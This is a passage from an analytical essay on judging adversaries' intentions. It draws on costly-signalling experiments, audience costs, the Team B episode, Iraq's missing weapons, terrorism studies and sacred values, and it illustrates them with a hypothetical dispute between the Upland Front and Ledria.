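The cost of a signal can fall now or later, and it can be fixed or depend on what the sender does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that this gives four combinations, of which Fearon had described two. The other two are instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a garrison. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the sender recovers at least part of them by carrying out the threat. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters has already spent the money, but the shelters would reduce the harm it suffers in a war, so its threat to fight becomes more believable.

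In December 2017 Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults. Each read about an invented Country X that threatened war over a disputed territory and sent a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The averages are below, with an example of how the Front might send each kind of signal.

| Kind of cost | What the Front might do | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
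|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Turn down a year of foreign aid | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Swear at a rally to fight if Ledria dams the river | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Promise a ridge garrison that it must feed every year | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Dig shelters that are useful only in a war | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made a threat more believable, as the theory predicts. But a small cost of either kind was no better than none, perhaps because it suggests that the sender could not afford a larger one. Instalment costs had a weak effect, and the difference between no cost and a high cost could easily be due to chance. Only reducible costs made threats more believable at both low and high levels.

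The wording also mattered a great deal. A signal that cost nothing scored 4.45 in one experiment and 3.11 in another, a bigger gap than most of the effects of cost. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of the people who read about a free threat found it credible. In Quek's earlier signalling games, where players could win money, those who received a free threat gave way about half the time. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so payment carried information about resolve, but the players who received a paid signal were no more likely to give way.

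Governments may read signals more carefully than players in a game do. Jervis noted that President Kennedy's blockade of Cuba in 1962 could have been a bluff, and that his moves in the Berlin crisis the year before were not very costly and did little to strengthen the American military position. Quek suggests that observers have overlooked other costs. Kennedy also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received that report just before he decided to write his 26 October letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

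Khrushchev had other alarming reports that day, including one that American forces had gone on higher alert, so nobody can say how much the hospitals mattered. Historians disagree about Cuba, which is a reason not to read too much theory into it. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over both Cuba and Vietnam because he interpreted it using microeconomics and American Cold War assumptions.

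Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that statements can be informative even when they cost nothing to make. Suppose the Front's envoy tells a Ledrian minister in private that the Front will fight if Ledria dams the river. No follower hears the threat, and making it costs nothing. But Ledria might respond by arming or looking for allies, and a Front that cared little about the river would not want to provoke that. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that Ledria's likely reaction is itself a cost, but that makes "only costly actions reveal intentions" a much less restrictive rule than it sounds. An analyst would then be wrong to ignore a statement just because it was only a statement, and would have to ask what the speaker had put at risk by making it.

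### Arming from fear and arming from ambition

Analysts usually watch military actions most closely, but these are often the hardest to interpret. Jervis is best known for his work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Two states that want only to keep what they have can then arm against each other, and even fight, because each sees the other's preparations as a threat. The Front may have bought its rockets to destroy Ledria or because it fears that Ledria will attack, and the rockets would cost the same and look the same in photographs in either case.

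According to Snyder's account of Jervis's work, this problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because a frightened state and an ambitious one will then want many of the same things, such as mobile forces and the high ground near the border. A state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours when defending is easier and offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If the Front spent its money on bunkers and anti-aircraft guns, that would reassure Ledria somewhat, but bridging equipment for the river would be harder to explain as defence.

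A country would want civilian shelters whether it planned to start a war or expected another country to start one, so the same shelters can support either reading. Carl Spaatz, a former head of the US Air Force whom Quek quotes, however, thought Soviet shelters could be one of the most significant indicators of Moscow's intentions. Quek's theory explains why shelters make a threat to fight more believable, but a country can make that threat to take territory or to keep it.

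Analysts also tend to make this mistake in one direction. Jervis argued that leaders underestimate how much of an adversary's behaviour is a response to their own. Before Ledria's advisor treats the Front's new rockets as evidence of ambition, it should check whether they arrived before or after Ledria moved an armoured brigade to the border. It should also ask what the Front would have bought if it had only been afraid. If it would have bought the same weapons, the purchase is evidence of what the Front could do in a war, but very little evidence of why it would start one.

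### When followers hold a leader to a vow

Leaders lose nothing by making a public threat or commitment, but going back on it can damage their standing with their own supporters. Political scientists call this damage an audience cost. Schelling's union officials deliberately exposed themselves to it. A leader who is posturing can also do so by accident, and become unable to settle.

The Front's original leaders valued the valley at 30 and a war at −10. Suppose each year of speeches about the whole of Ledria adds 5 to the punishment the leader would suffer for signing a treaty. After four years the treaty is still worth 10 to the leader, so the leader would sign it. After nine years it is worth −15, and the leader would rather fight. The leader still wants only the valley and has never believed the charter. But an observer who still called the leader a bluffer in the ninth year would have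 missed that the speeches had made the leader unwilling to sign.

This complicates any attempt to sort adversaries into those who mean what they say and those who do not. If followers would punish a retreat, the vow is a costly signal, and Ledria should take it seriously as a guide to what the leader will do, though it is still poor evidence of what the leader wants. Secret talks can make it easier for the leader to settle, since, as Schelling noted, the tactic of making a public vow fails if the public never sees the opening demand or the final terms.

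Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are. Most of the evidence for them comes from survey experiments, which describe a crisis to people and ask what they think of a president who makes a threat and then backs down. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports one from the 2016 presidential transition. Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down, even though they disagreed about almost everything else about him. But Trump and Barack Obama could both reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted that excuse from Trump.

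People who punish a leader for backing down from a threat may object to the broken word or to the resulting policy. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tried to separate the two by also asking about a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They found that the president lost support in both cases, but more for backing down from a threat. Consistency therefore seems to matter, but it isn't all people care about.

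The historical evidence for the theory is much weaker. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian whose 2012 study Quek quotes, examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had played a crucial role in any of them. In the *Introduction* to a book on tying hands, Reiter (2025) argues that leaders mostly avoid doing so because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back out. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war. He also finds that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon each pretended to be madder than they were, and that the tactic failed each time.

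Supporters of the theory can answer that leaders who fear punishment will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians will find few leaders who were punished for abandoning one. This is a fair reply to anyone who only counts punished leaders, but it does not fully answer Trachtenberg, who looked for signs that the mechanism had affected how crises turned out.

None of this evidence is about people like the Front's leader. The experiments surveyed American voters about presidents, and the histories are mostly about great powers. Both concern threats to start fighting, while the charter is a promise never to stop fighting. Quek cites several studies that find audience costs in authoritarian states, and the leader of an armed movement may face a more dangerous audience than a president. In December 1921 Michael Collins signed a treaty that gave Ireland less than the republic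 its fighters had sworn to defend, and Irish opponents of the treaty killed him in an ambush the following August. Collins still signed, so even that much danger does not make a settlement impossible.

The most useful thing for an advisor to find out is how the vow would be enforced. The Front's leader might face a council that can vote him out or a rocket commander with a grudge, and either would make retreat dangerous. But if the leader controls the newspapers and has abandoned two earlier promises without trouble, the audience cost is probably small. Reiter's point about treaties also applies. The charter's statement that Ledria shall cease to exist gives no date, so a leader who wanted a way out could say that the time has not yet come.

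### Behaviour before motive

In *Behavior Over Mind*, a paper from the Israeli think tank JISS, Gabi Siboni and Ivan Barbato turn this view into a method for intelligence analysts. They tell analysts to start with what an adversary does, and only then to introduce theories about its intentions, as hypotheses to test against its behaviour. They argue that intentions are hidden, can change overnight and are easy to fake, whereas expensive, large-scale preparations are hard to fake for long.

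Siboni and Barbato give most weight to whatever restricts an adversary's later choices, such as equipment that takes years to buy, long training programmes, binding orders and deployments that are hard to reverse. They say analysts should next check whether independent sources agree, and only then consider speeches, propaganda and leaks, mainly as ideas to test against behaviour. Bick and Potter recommend almost the reverse order for judging a leader's ultimate aims.

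The paper also asks for what it calls an auditable behavioural chain, which lists the observations behind a judgment, what they reveal about the adversary's constraints, and what would change the analyst's mind. If Ledria's advisor thought that the Front was preparing to attack across the river by summer, its chain might look like this:

- The Front ordered bridging equipment eighteen months ago and cancelled a road to pay for it.
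- Two battalions have practised crossing at night since October, according to both satellite images and a defector.
- Fuel and medical supplies have moved from the provincial capital to the riverbank.
- The judgment would be wrong if the Front sent its fighters home for the spring harvest, or moved the fuel back and left the bridges in storage.

The last line matters most, because it gives the minister something to check.

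Russia's preparations against Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22 best illustrate the method's strengths. Moscow denied that it would invade, but it moved fuel, ammunition, blood supplies and engineers with bridging equipment towards the border. The paper argues that analysts should have focused less on whether the Kremlin wanted war in the abstract and more on whether Russia had committed the resources needed to invade at short notice. By February, commercial satellite photographs showed that it had.

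The method does less well on the failures that the paper cites from Israel's own history. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, Israeli intelligence had plenty of evidence of preparations, but believed that the two countries would not attack unless certain conditions were met, and dismissed the preparations as bluff or routine. Starting with behaviour would probably have helped there. Whether it would have helped before October 2023 is less clear. Hamas had stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller Palestinian group. That restraint was also behaviour, and it seemed to support the theory that Hamas was deterred. Siboni and Barbato would reply that Hamas kept training and rehearsing for the attack, and that analysts should have given those activities more weight because of the captured plan. They are right, but this means that the analysts needed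 a hypothesis about Hamas's intentions to know which behaviour to look at.

The chain for the river crossing also doesn't show whether the Front would settle. Ledria needs a second chain for that, built from different observations. These could include whether the Front has kept ceasefires when it would have gained by breaking them, whether it punishes members who break them, and whether its leaders have begun to prepare followers to accept less than the whole of Ledria. A leader who jails a popular commander for firing on a Ledrian patrol has accepted a political loss at home to keep the truce. One arrest is weak evidence, since the commander may have been a rival, but several such acts would be better evidence of the Front's willingness to settle than any number of satellite photographs.

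The study of intentions is less developed than this method might suggest. Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), a collection of essays for American defence and intelligence officials, notes in its foreword that nearly everyone thinks intent is essential, but that no coherent body of research addresses it. In one of the essays, Yarhi-Milo distinguishes three things an observer might use to infer intentions: military capabilities, military doctrine, and costly behaviour such as joining a binding institution or intervening abroad. An adversary might expand its army while adopting a more defensive doctrine and signing an arms control treaty, and an analyst told only to look at behaviour would not know which of these to believe.

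### Waiting for proof

Siboni and Barbato answer the objection that behaviour can be deceptive. They recommend looking for persistence and for the dull supporting details that a feint would leave out. A harder objection is that the most convincing actions may come too late to be useful, since a government that waits for proof of an adversary's intentions may have to let the adversary carry them out. Hitler's seizure of Prague settled the argument about his aims, but by then he also had Czechoslovakia's arms factories.

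The usual reply is that costly behaviour begins long before an attack. The Front cannot cross the river without bridges it had to order eighteen months earlier, and Rumbold was already reporting on military training for children in the spring of 1933. This is true, but early preparations are also the easiest to explain by fear, and clearer evidence tends to come when there is less time to use it. A frightened movement trains its young people and buys weapons. It is much less likely to move its blood supplies to the riverbank a week before the thaw, but by then Ledria has only a week to respond.

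So Ledria needs stronger evidence for some precautions than for others. Fairly weak evidence can justify building air defences, since they will do little harm if the Front is merely afraid. Bombing the bridging equipment would need far stronger evidence, because it would start a war that might not otherwise have happened.

Ledria can also try to get evidence sooner by asking the Front to give something up. Economists call this screening, in which the uninformed side designs an offer that different kinds of people will answer differently. Ledria might return the northern end of the valley if the Front moves its long-range rockets fifty kilometres back, where foreign observers can count them. If the Front breaks the agreement, Ledria will have lost a few villages but learned about the Front's intentions before giving up the rest. But a Front that plans to cheat later will gladly make a small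 sacrifice now if it expects a large gain, so Ledria has to ask for more at each stage as it gives up more.

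## The view that threats are usually exaggerated

Until a government has better evidence about what an adversary wants, its analysts have to make assumptions, and critics of threat inflation say those analysts usually assume the worst. According to these critics, analysts treat a vow as a plan and a weapons purchase as preparation for attack, and if the attack never comes, they conclude that the adversary is biding its time. The critics blame this partly on fear, which leads analysts to read ambiguous evidence as threatening, and partly on how seldom officials suffer for raising a false alarm.

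The best-documented example is Team B, the CIA's outside panel of 1976.

### Team B

Each year the American intelligence agencies wrote a secret joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. By 1975 some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who oversaw the agencies for the White House, thought these estimates understated the Soviet threat. They had some reason to think so. From 1963 to 1968 the estimators had predicted fewer Soviet intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union later built, because they assumed Moscow would be content with a force no larger than America's. By 1976 the CIA had also raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent.

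The board wanted outside experts to examine the same secret data and reach their own conclusions. William Colby, the CIA's director, opposed the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in June 1976. The CIA set up three panels. Two dealt with air defences and missile accuracy, and the third, now called Team B, dealt with Soviet strategic objectives. Its chairman, a Harvard historian of Russia, described its work ten years later in *Team B* (Pipes, 1986). The members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, and Daniel Graham, the recently retired head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency. The team first met on 25 August and exchanged drafts with the official estimators at the end of October.

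Team B's task was to decide "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested (excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives*, 2025). Nobody was assigned to argue that the objectives were less ambitious. The members also chose to describe what the Soviets wanted without assessing their chances of success.

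Team B started from Soviet doctrine. Soviet leaders spoke of the "worldwide triumph of socialism", which Team B took to mean Soviet domination of the world. Its members saw nothing in Soviet behaviour to justify dismissing the phrase as rhetoric. They accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you would in its place. American strategists regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B argued that CIA analysts had assumed the Soviets did too. Team B concluded from Soviet military writing that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and wanted nuclear superiority for that purpose.

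Team B had to explain why leaders with such aims had usually been cautious. It pointed to the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. It argued that Soviet doctrine required caution and deception when this balance was unfavourable, but that the Party had a duty to press its advantage when the balance improved. Team B therefore saw détente, the relaxation of tension with the West, as another way to compete.

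That could have been true, but it made Soviet restraint useless as evidence, just as Rumbold's reasoning had done with Hitler's peaceful speeches. Rumbold at least kept watching for things that might change his mind. Team B considered it ominous even that American intelligence had found no sign of the Soviets developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. But if finding such a programme would have raised the estimate of the threat, failing to find one has to lower it, at least a little.

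Team B predicted that within ten years the Soviets might well expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly. It thought the danger could peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

### What later evidence refuted and what it supported

Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA in the 1950s, checked Team B's claims after the Cold War. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he concluded that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

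| What Team B claimed or feared | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | They had 235 |
| They would field a mobile defence against missiles | They never did |
| They might convert medium-range SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| The mobile SS-16 missile programme might not stay small | They deployed none |
| The needs of the civilian economy would not restrain their strategic forces | They had just slowed military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |
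| Civil defence was part of a plan to survive and win a nuclear war | The CIA later expected 40 million immediate casualties even with full sheltering and evacuation |

By 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was urging radical disarmament. Garthoff was hardly neutral, since he had helped to negotiate the SALT arms agreements, which several members of Team B opposed, but the number of bombers is a matter of fact. The official estimators also exaggerated, though by less. Every year from 1974 to 1986, they overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

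The best evidence on what Soviet leaders intended comes from the people who served them. In the early 1990s, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet generals, military analysts and weapons-industry managers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study and set out its main findings in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

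The interviews contradict Team B's claim that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the country could not win one even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens. When they asked him to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

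But Team B was right that the Soviets wanted superiority, especially in the number of intercontinental missiles. Soviet leaders also kept the option of striking first if they saw the United States preparing to attack. American officials had come to think such a strike unlikely, and could have made a terrible mistake in a crisis as a result.

Team B was wrong about Soviet motives. Nearly all of the former Soviet officials said they had expected an American first strike. They had seen in satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and poorly protected from above, and reasoned that such vulnerable missiles were useful only for attacking first. The heads of the Soviet arms industry also had enough influence to produce more weapons than the armed forces had requested, and they resisted cuts that would have eliminated jobs. The growth of the arsenal, which some American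 analysts saw as proof of aggressive intentions, was therefore partly the result of industrial lobbying.

Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the study, was not fully convinced that industrialists had determined the size of the Soviet forces. Retired officials also have reasons to remember their intentions as defensive, and their memories were sometimes decades old. Still, the officials admitted that they wanted superiority and planned for pre-emption, which people trying to improve their reputations might have left out.

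### What can be said for Team B

Pipes wrote his defence in 1986, before any of this testimony was available. He argued that nobody can assess weapons without some theory of why their owner wants them, just as a knife bought by a chef means something different from one bought by a gang leader. He concluded that the CIA's analysts had a theory of Soviet motives whether they admitted it or not, and he thought they had borrowed it from American scientists who believed that nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence.

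In 1960 the official American estimators expected the Soviets to deploy 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, but the Soviets eventually deployed 709. Garthoff attributes this mistake to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as you do. American planners thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral to a nuclear war, while the Soviets had American nuclear forces based near their borders. An analyst who understood Soviet thinking would have predicted more missiles and seen that fear was a good explanation for them.

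Pipes complained that his critics had attacked Team B's motives without asking whether its main conclusion was true. His complaint was often fair, and Team B was right about superiority. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of like-minded members, arguing that their purpose was to test the official view. A similar panel in 1962, he said, might have consisted of people who doubted that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. A one-sided panel can be useful if its readers remember that it is arguing for one side. But someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, and many people took them as impartial findings.

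Pipes believed that Team B had forced the CIA to change its mind. Howard Stoertz, who had run the official estimate, disagreed in a letter to the magazine that published Pipes's article. He wrote that the estimators had been growing more worried for years, mainly because of new evidence about Soviet programmes. But he gave the outside panels some credit for the greater attention given to Soviet military doctrine in later estimates.

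Team B made its most instructive mistake about that doctrine. Pipes argued that Soviet military journals always expressed the official view because censors controlled them. He was right, but according to the interviews, nobody in the leadership believed the official claim that the country could survive a nuclear war. The Upland Front's schoolbooks may also express an official view and be a poor guide to what its commanders expect from a war.

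Soviet leaders may also have sincerely believed in the worldwide triumph of socialism but refused to risk a nuclear war to bring it about. Team B would have had trouble seeing this possibility because it had decided not to consider the chances of success.

### The same mistake in Moscow

Soviet intelligence exaggerated threats too. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, began a programme called RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States. KGB officers in Western capitals watched for lights burning late in ministries and for unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then alarmed Moscow further.

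A Soviet version of Team B could have found plenty of evidence of American hostility. In 1982 Ronald Reagan told the British Parliament that the march of freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on "the ash-heap of history". NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The Americans also had a plan to strike first if they received unequivocal warning of a Soviet attack, as Burr and Savranskaya point out. An analyst in Moscow who took Reagan's ideology literally and explained his restraint as patience could have concluded that he intended to destroy the Soviet state by force. Reagan wanted communism to disappear, but he did not intend to start a war to achieve it.

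In November 1983 NATO staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the body that had proposed Team B, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles disputed this in 2020, arguing from Eastern bloc records that Soviet leaders never expected an attack that week and that RYaN was still far from operational.

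Even if he is right about that week, the interviews suggest that the broader fear of an American first strike was real. Reagan was slow to understand this fear, but that same month he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the Americans ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one.

### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to building a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence agencies had thought. The agencies were determined not to miss such a programme again. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but did not keep the records to prove it, and its officials lied to inspectors and obstructed them for years.

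In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear part. The United States invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search, reported in 2004 that the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, had wanted the United Nations to believe that the weapons were gone, so that it would lift its sanctions. But he had also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to suspect that he still had some. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

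Historians disagree about how deliberate this ambiguity was. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi records that the regime feared further punishment if it admitted its past lies, and that its leaders struggled to make frightened subordinates cooperate. Whether or not the ambiguity was deliberate, Saddam had good reasons to behave suspiciously even without weapons. His evasions were therefore much weaker evidence of hidden weapons than officials in Washington supposed.

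Analysts had good reasons to start from a high estimate, since Saddam had used chemical weapons against both Iranians and Iraqi Kurds, but they were wrong to let nothing lower it. A presidential commission found in 2005 that they had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. When inspectors searched and found nothing, analysts could attribute this to Iraqi concealment, much as Team B had worried about an anti-submarine programme that nobody could find.

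This mistake was mainly about Iraq's weapons. The same agencies were more careful about what Saddam would do. They judged that he was holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving it a stronger case for war, which implied that the United States could deter him. President George W. Bush nevertheless argued that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud.

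### Inferring extreme ends from extreme means

The political scientist Max Abrahms thinks that people exaggerate the aims of armed groups because they tend to assume that an action's effect was its purpose. If a boy sees his mother shut the door and the room becomes quieter, he concludes that she wanted quiet. When a bomb in a market kills civilians and spreads terror, the survivors conclude that the bombers want to destroy their society. They then see no point in conceding anything, even if the group has asked only for a province.

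In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined 28 groups that the US State Department listed as terrorist organisations, which had 42 policy aims between them. He took the groups' stated aims as a reliable guide to what they wanted, so part of his complaint is that people do not believe groups that declare limited aims.

The groups achieved three of the 42 aims, or 7 percent, even though Abrahms counted partial successes. They succeeded in three of the eight cases where they wanted territory and failed in all 22 where they wanted to transform or destroy a state. The three successes were by Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, which Abrahms classified as mainly attacking military targets. No group that mainly attacked civilians achieved its aims, and he concluded that the choice of target mattered more than the aim.

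He has too little data to show this. Only eight of the aims were territorial. Groups that mainly attacked military targets held five of those and achieved three, while groups that mainly attacked civilians held three and achieved none. Reclassifying a single group could change this comparison. *Do the Means Match the Ends* (Talibova and Wayne, 2017) describes the Tamil Tigers as mainly attacking civilians. If this is right, groups that mainly attacked military targets achieved two of four territorial aims, and groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved one of four.

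Abrahms also describes how Russian opinion changed after bombs in three apartment buildings killed 229 people in September 1999. Moscow blamed the Chechens, who had been seeking independence, although nobody has definitively established who was responsible. During the first Chechen war, Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to more fighting by two to one. After the bombings those proportions reversed, and only 15 percent of Russians thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. The bombings were probably an important cause of this change, but militants based in Chechnya had also invaded neighbouring Dagestan a month earlier, which gave Russians another reason to think independence would not satisfy the Chechens.

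To isolate the effect of violence, Abrahms ran a survey experiment, which he published in 2013. He used a national sample of adults, according to the abstract that Schneier (2013), in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*, reproduces. Young, in *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics*, describes the design. Everyone read about a group that had taken American hostages, demanded the release of some imprisoned comrades, and promised to lay down its weapons in return. In one version the group left the hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them. (Abrahms's own account in ProSocial World's *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (2023) gives a small payment as an example of the demand.)

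People who read that the hostages had died were 20 percent more likely to give the group's aims the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale, and 23 percent more likely to think the group would keep its weapons after getting what it wanted. Young does not give the underlying percentages, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The respondents may not have been mistaken. Killing hostages is relevant to whether a group will keep its promises. To call the inference a bias, Abrahms would need to show that groups that kill hostages are no more extreme or treacherous than others. Young also objects that this was one experiment on Americans, whose answers might reflect the September 2001 attacks. He adds that many groups that use terrorism do have extreme aims, and his examples include al-Qaeda, Hamas and the Tamil Tigers. The Tamil Tigers wanted their own state,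 which Abrahms counts as a limited aim, so part of the disagreement is about what "extreme" means.

Talibova and Wayne used data on 69,540 attacks by 600 groups between 1970 and 2015 to test whether a group's tactics follow its aims. They found that tactics do follow aims, though not in the way the public seems to assume. Groups with limited aims were more likely to attack civilians and to use conventional weapons such as guns and knives. Groups with maximalist aims were more likely to attack government targets and to use more spectacular weapons such as explosives, and their attacks killed more people.

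They explain this by the groups' strategies. A group that wants a policy change can hope to wear the public down until voters demand a concession. A group that wants to overthrow the state cannot expect anyone to concede that, so it tries to provoke a harsh response that will bring it recruits. Talibova and Wayne count secession as a maximalist aim and Abrahms does not, so the two studies divide groups differently.

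Suppose 60 percent of groups with limited aims mainly attack civilians, compared with 40 percent of groups with maximalist aims. Ledria's analysts think the Front is equally likely to have either kind of aim, then learn that most of its attacks are shootings in markets. They should lower the chance that its aims are maximalist from 50 to 40 percent. The Ledrian public, however, would probably become much more confident that its aims are maximalist. If the Front instead blew up the interior ministry, the analysts would have more reason to worry about its aims, though even a maximalist aim would not show that the Front was irreconcilable.

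### Why officials go on raising false alarms

Even unbiased analysts can exaggerate threats if their superiors punish missed attacks more than false alarms. Suppose an analyst expects to lose ten times as much for missing an attack as for raising a false alarm. The analyst then has reason to issue a warning whenever the chance of attack is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. That may be sensible, for the same reason that people put up with smoke alarms that go off when they burn toast. But most warnings issued near that threshold will be false, and a minister who hears "they are preparing to attack" is likely to assume the chance is much higher than 9 percent.

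Institutions can have their own reasons to exaggerate a threat. Garthoff recounts that the US Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles, dissented from the official view of Soviet aims in most of the relevant estimates for thirty years. In December 1960 its intelligence staff warned that within 24 months the Soviets might feel strong enough to make the United States choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis that followed arose from Soviet weakness, and it was the Soviets who backed down, but the Air Force continued to dissent.

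Team B's errors did its allies little harm. Nitze had helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending and shared Team B's outlook. According to Pipes, nearly thirty of the committee's members received high posts in the first weeks of the Reagan administration, before anyone could have checked most of Team B's predictions.

In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) recalls working among American analysts in the 1980s who disagreed fiercely about Soviet intentions, but attacked anyone who called the evidence ambiguous even more fiercely than they attacked each other. Hines was drawn into the dispute too. To counter colleagues who thought the Soviets would use nuclear weapons almost casually, he stressed how hard the Soviets were working on ways to fight without them. Some officials took this to mean that the Soviets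 were preparing to start a conventional war, which Hines did not believe.

The incentives can also work the other way. Team B accused the official estimators of playing down the Soviet build-up because they knew an alarming estimate would hurt détente and arms control. An analyst may find it just as awkward to report a threat to a government that wants a deal as it was to question one in Washington in 2002.

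Even so, false alarms, like missed agreements, are harder to learn from than surprise attacks. When a predicted attack does not happen, the people who predicted it can say that their warning prevented it, and sometimes they will be right. Supporters of Reagan's military build-up can say this about the Soviet challenge that Team B expected in the 1980s, and nobody can test whether they are right. Iraq is an exception because the United States occupied the country and searched it. Very few false alarms are checked that way, so there have probably been more than anyone knows about.

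That still does not show that threats are *usually* exaggerated. Critics choose Team B and Iraq because they were spectacular mistakes, just as people who want governments to believe declared aims choose Hitler. Analysts had also underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s and Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and some of them overcorrected, which helped to cause the later exaggerations. Someone who responds to the error over Iraq by discounting every alarming estimate could overcorrect in the other direction.

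## The view that sincere refusals can still be moved

The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges argue that even a sincere refusal can be moved. People who take vows literally and people who discount them often assume otherwise. Since 2004, Atran, Ginges and their colleagues have asked thousands of Palestinians, Israelis and others about compromises that many of them swear never to make. They found that offers of money tend to harden the most sincere refusals, but an apology or an admission by the enemy can soften them.

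### A sacred value and a high price

Suppose Ledria offers two hill families 10,000 crowns each to sign away their claims to the valley, and both reply that they will never sell. The first family is holding out for more money and would sign for 500,000. The second regards its claim as sacred, so an offer of 500,000 would offend it more than 10,000 did. Because both families gave the same first answer, Ledria has to raise the offer and see how each responds to tell them apart.

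Atran's team saw the second family's reaction in 2005, when they asked Palestinians about compensating the families of suicide bombers. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports that people found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and 100,000 much more acceptable than a million. In interviews, people would accept a small payment to a household that had lost a wage earner or its home, but they felt a large one would make it look as if the bomber had died for money.

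Someone who would compromise for a high price may agonise over a generous offer, but someone with a sacred value often doesn't, because they have ruled out the trade from the start. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make a choice easier for this reason, even when it is upsetting. If the Front's council takes three weeks to reject the port revenues and asks for the customs figures, it would probably accept a large enough offer.

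Sacred values are not infinitely valuable to the people who hold them, because people must sometimes choose between two of them, such as religion and family. Sceptics go further and call most of them "pseudo-sacred". *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that psychologists have mostly studied these values when little was at stake, and that people must defer to them less as the stakes rise because nobody has unlimited resources for every sacred cause. But some evidence suggests that people mean what they say. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which people first said whether any sum would make them switch sides on various issues. Their refusals strongly predicted whether they would auction off the same positions for real money. However, the test involved individuals and modest sums, which is very different from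 a government deciding whether to accept a ruined economy.

### Three versions of an unwelcome peace

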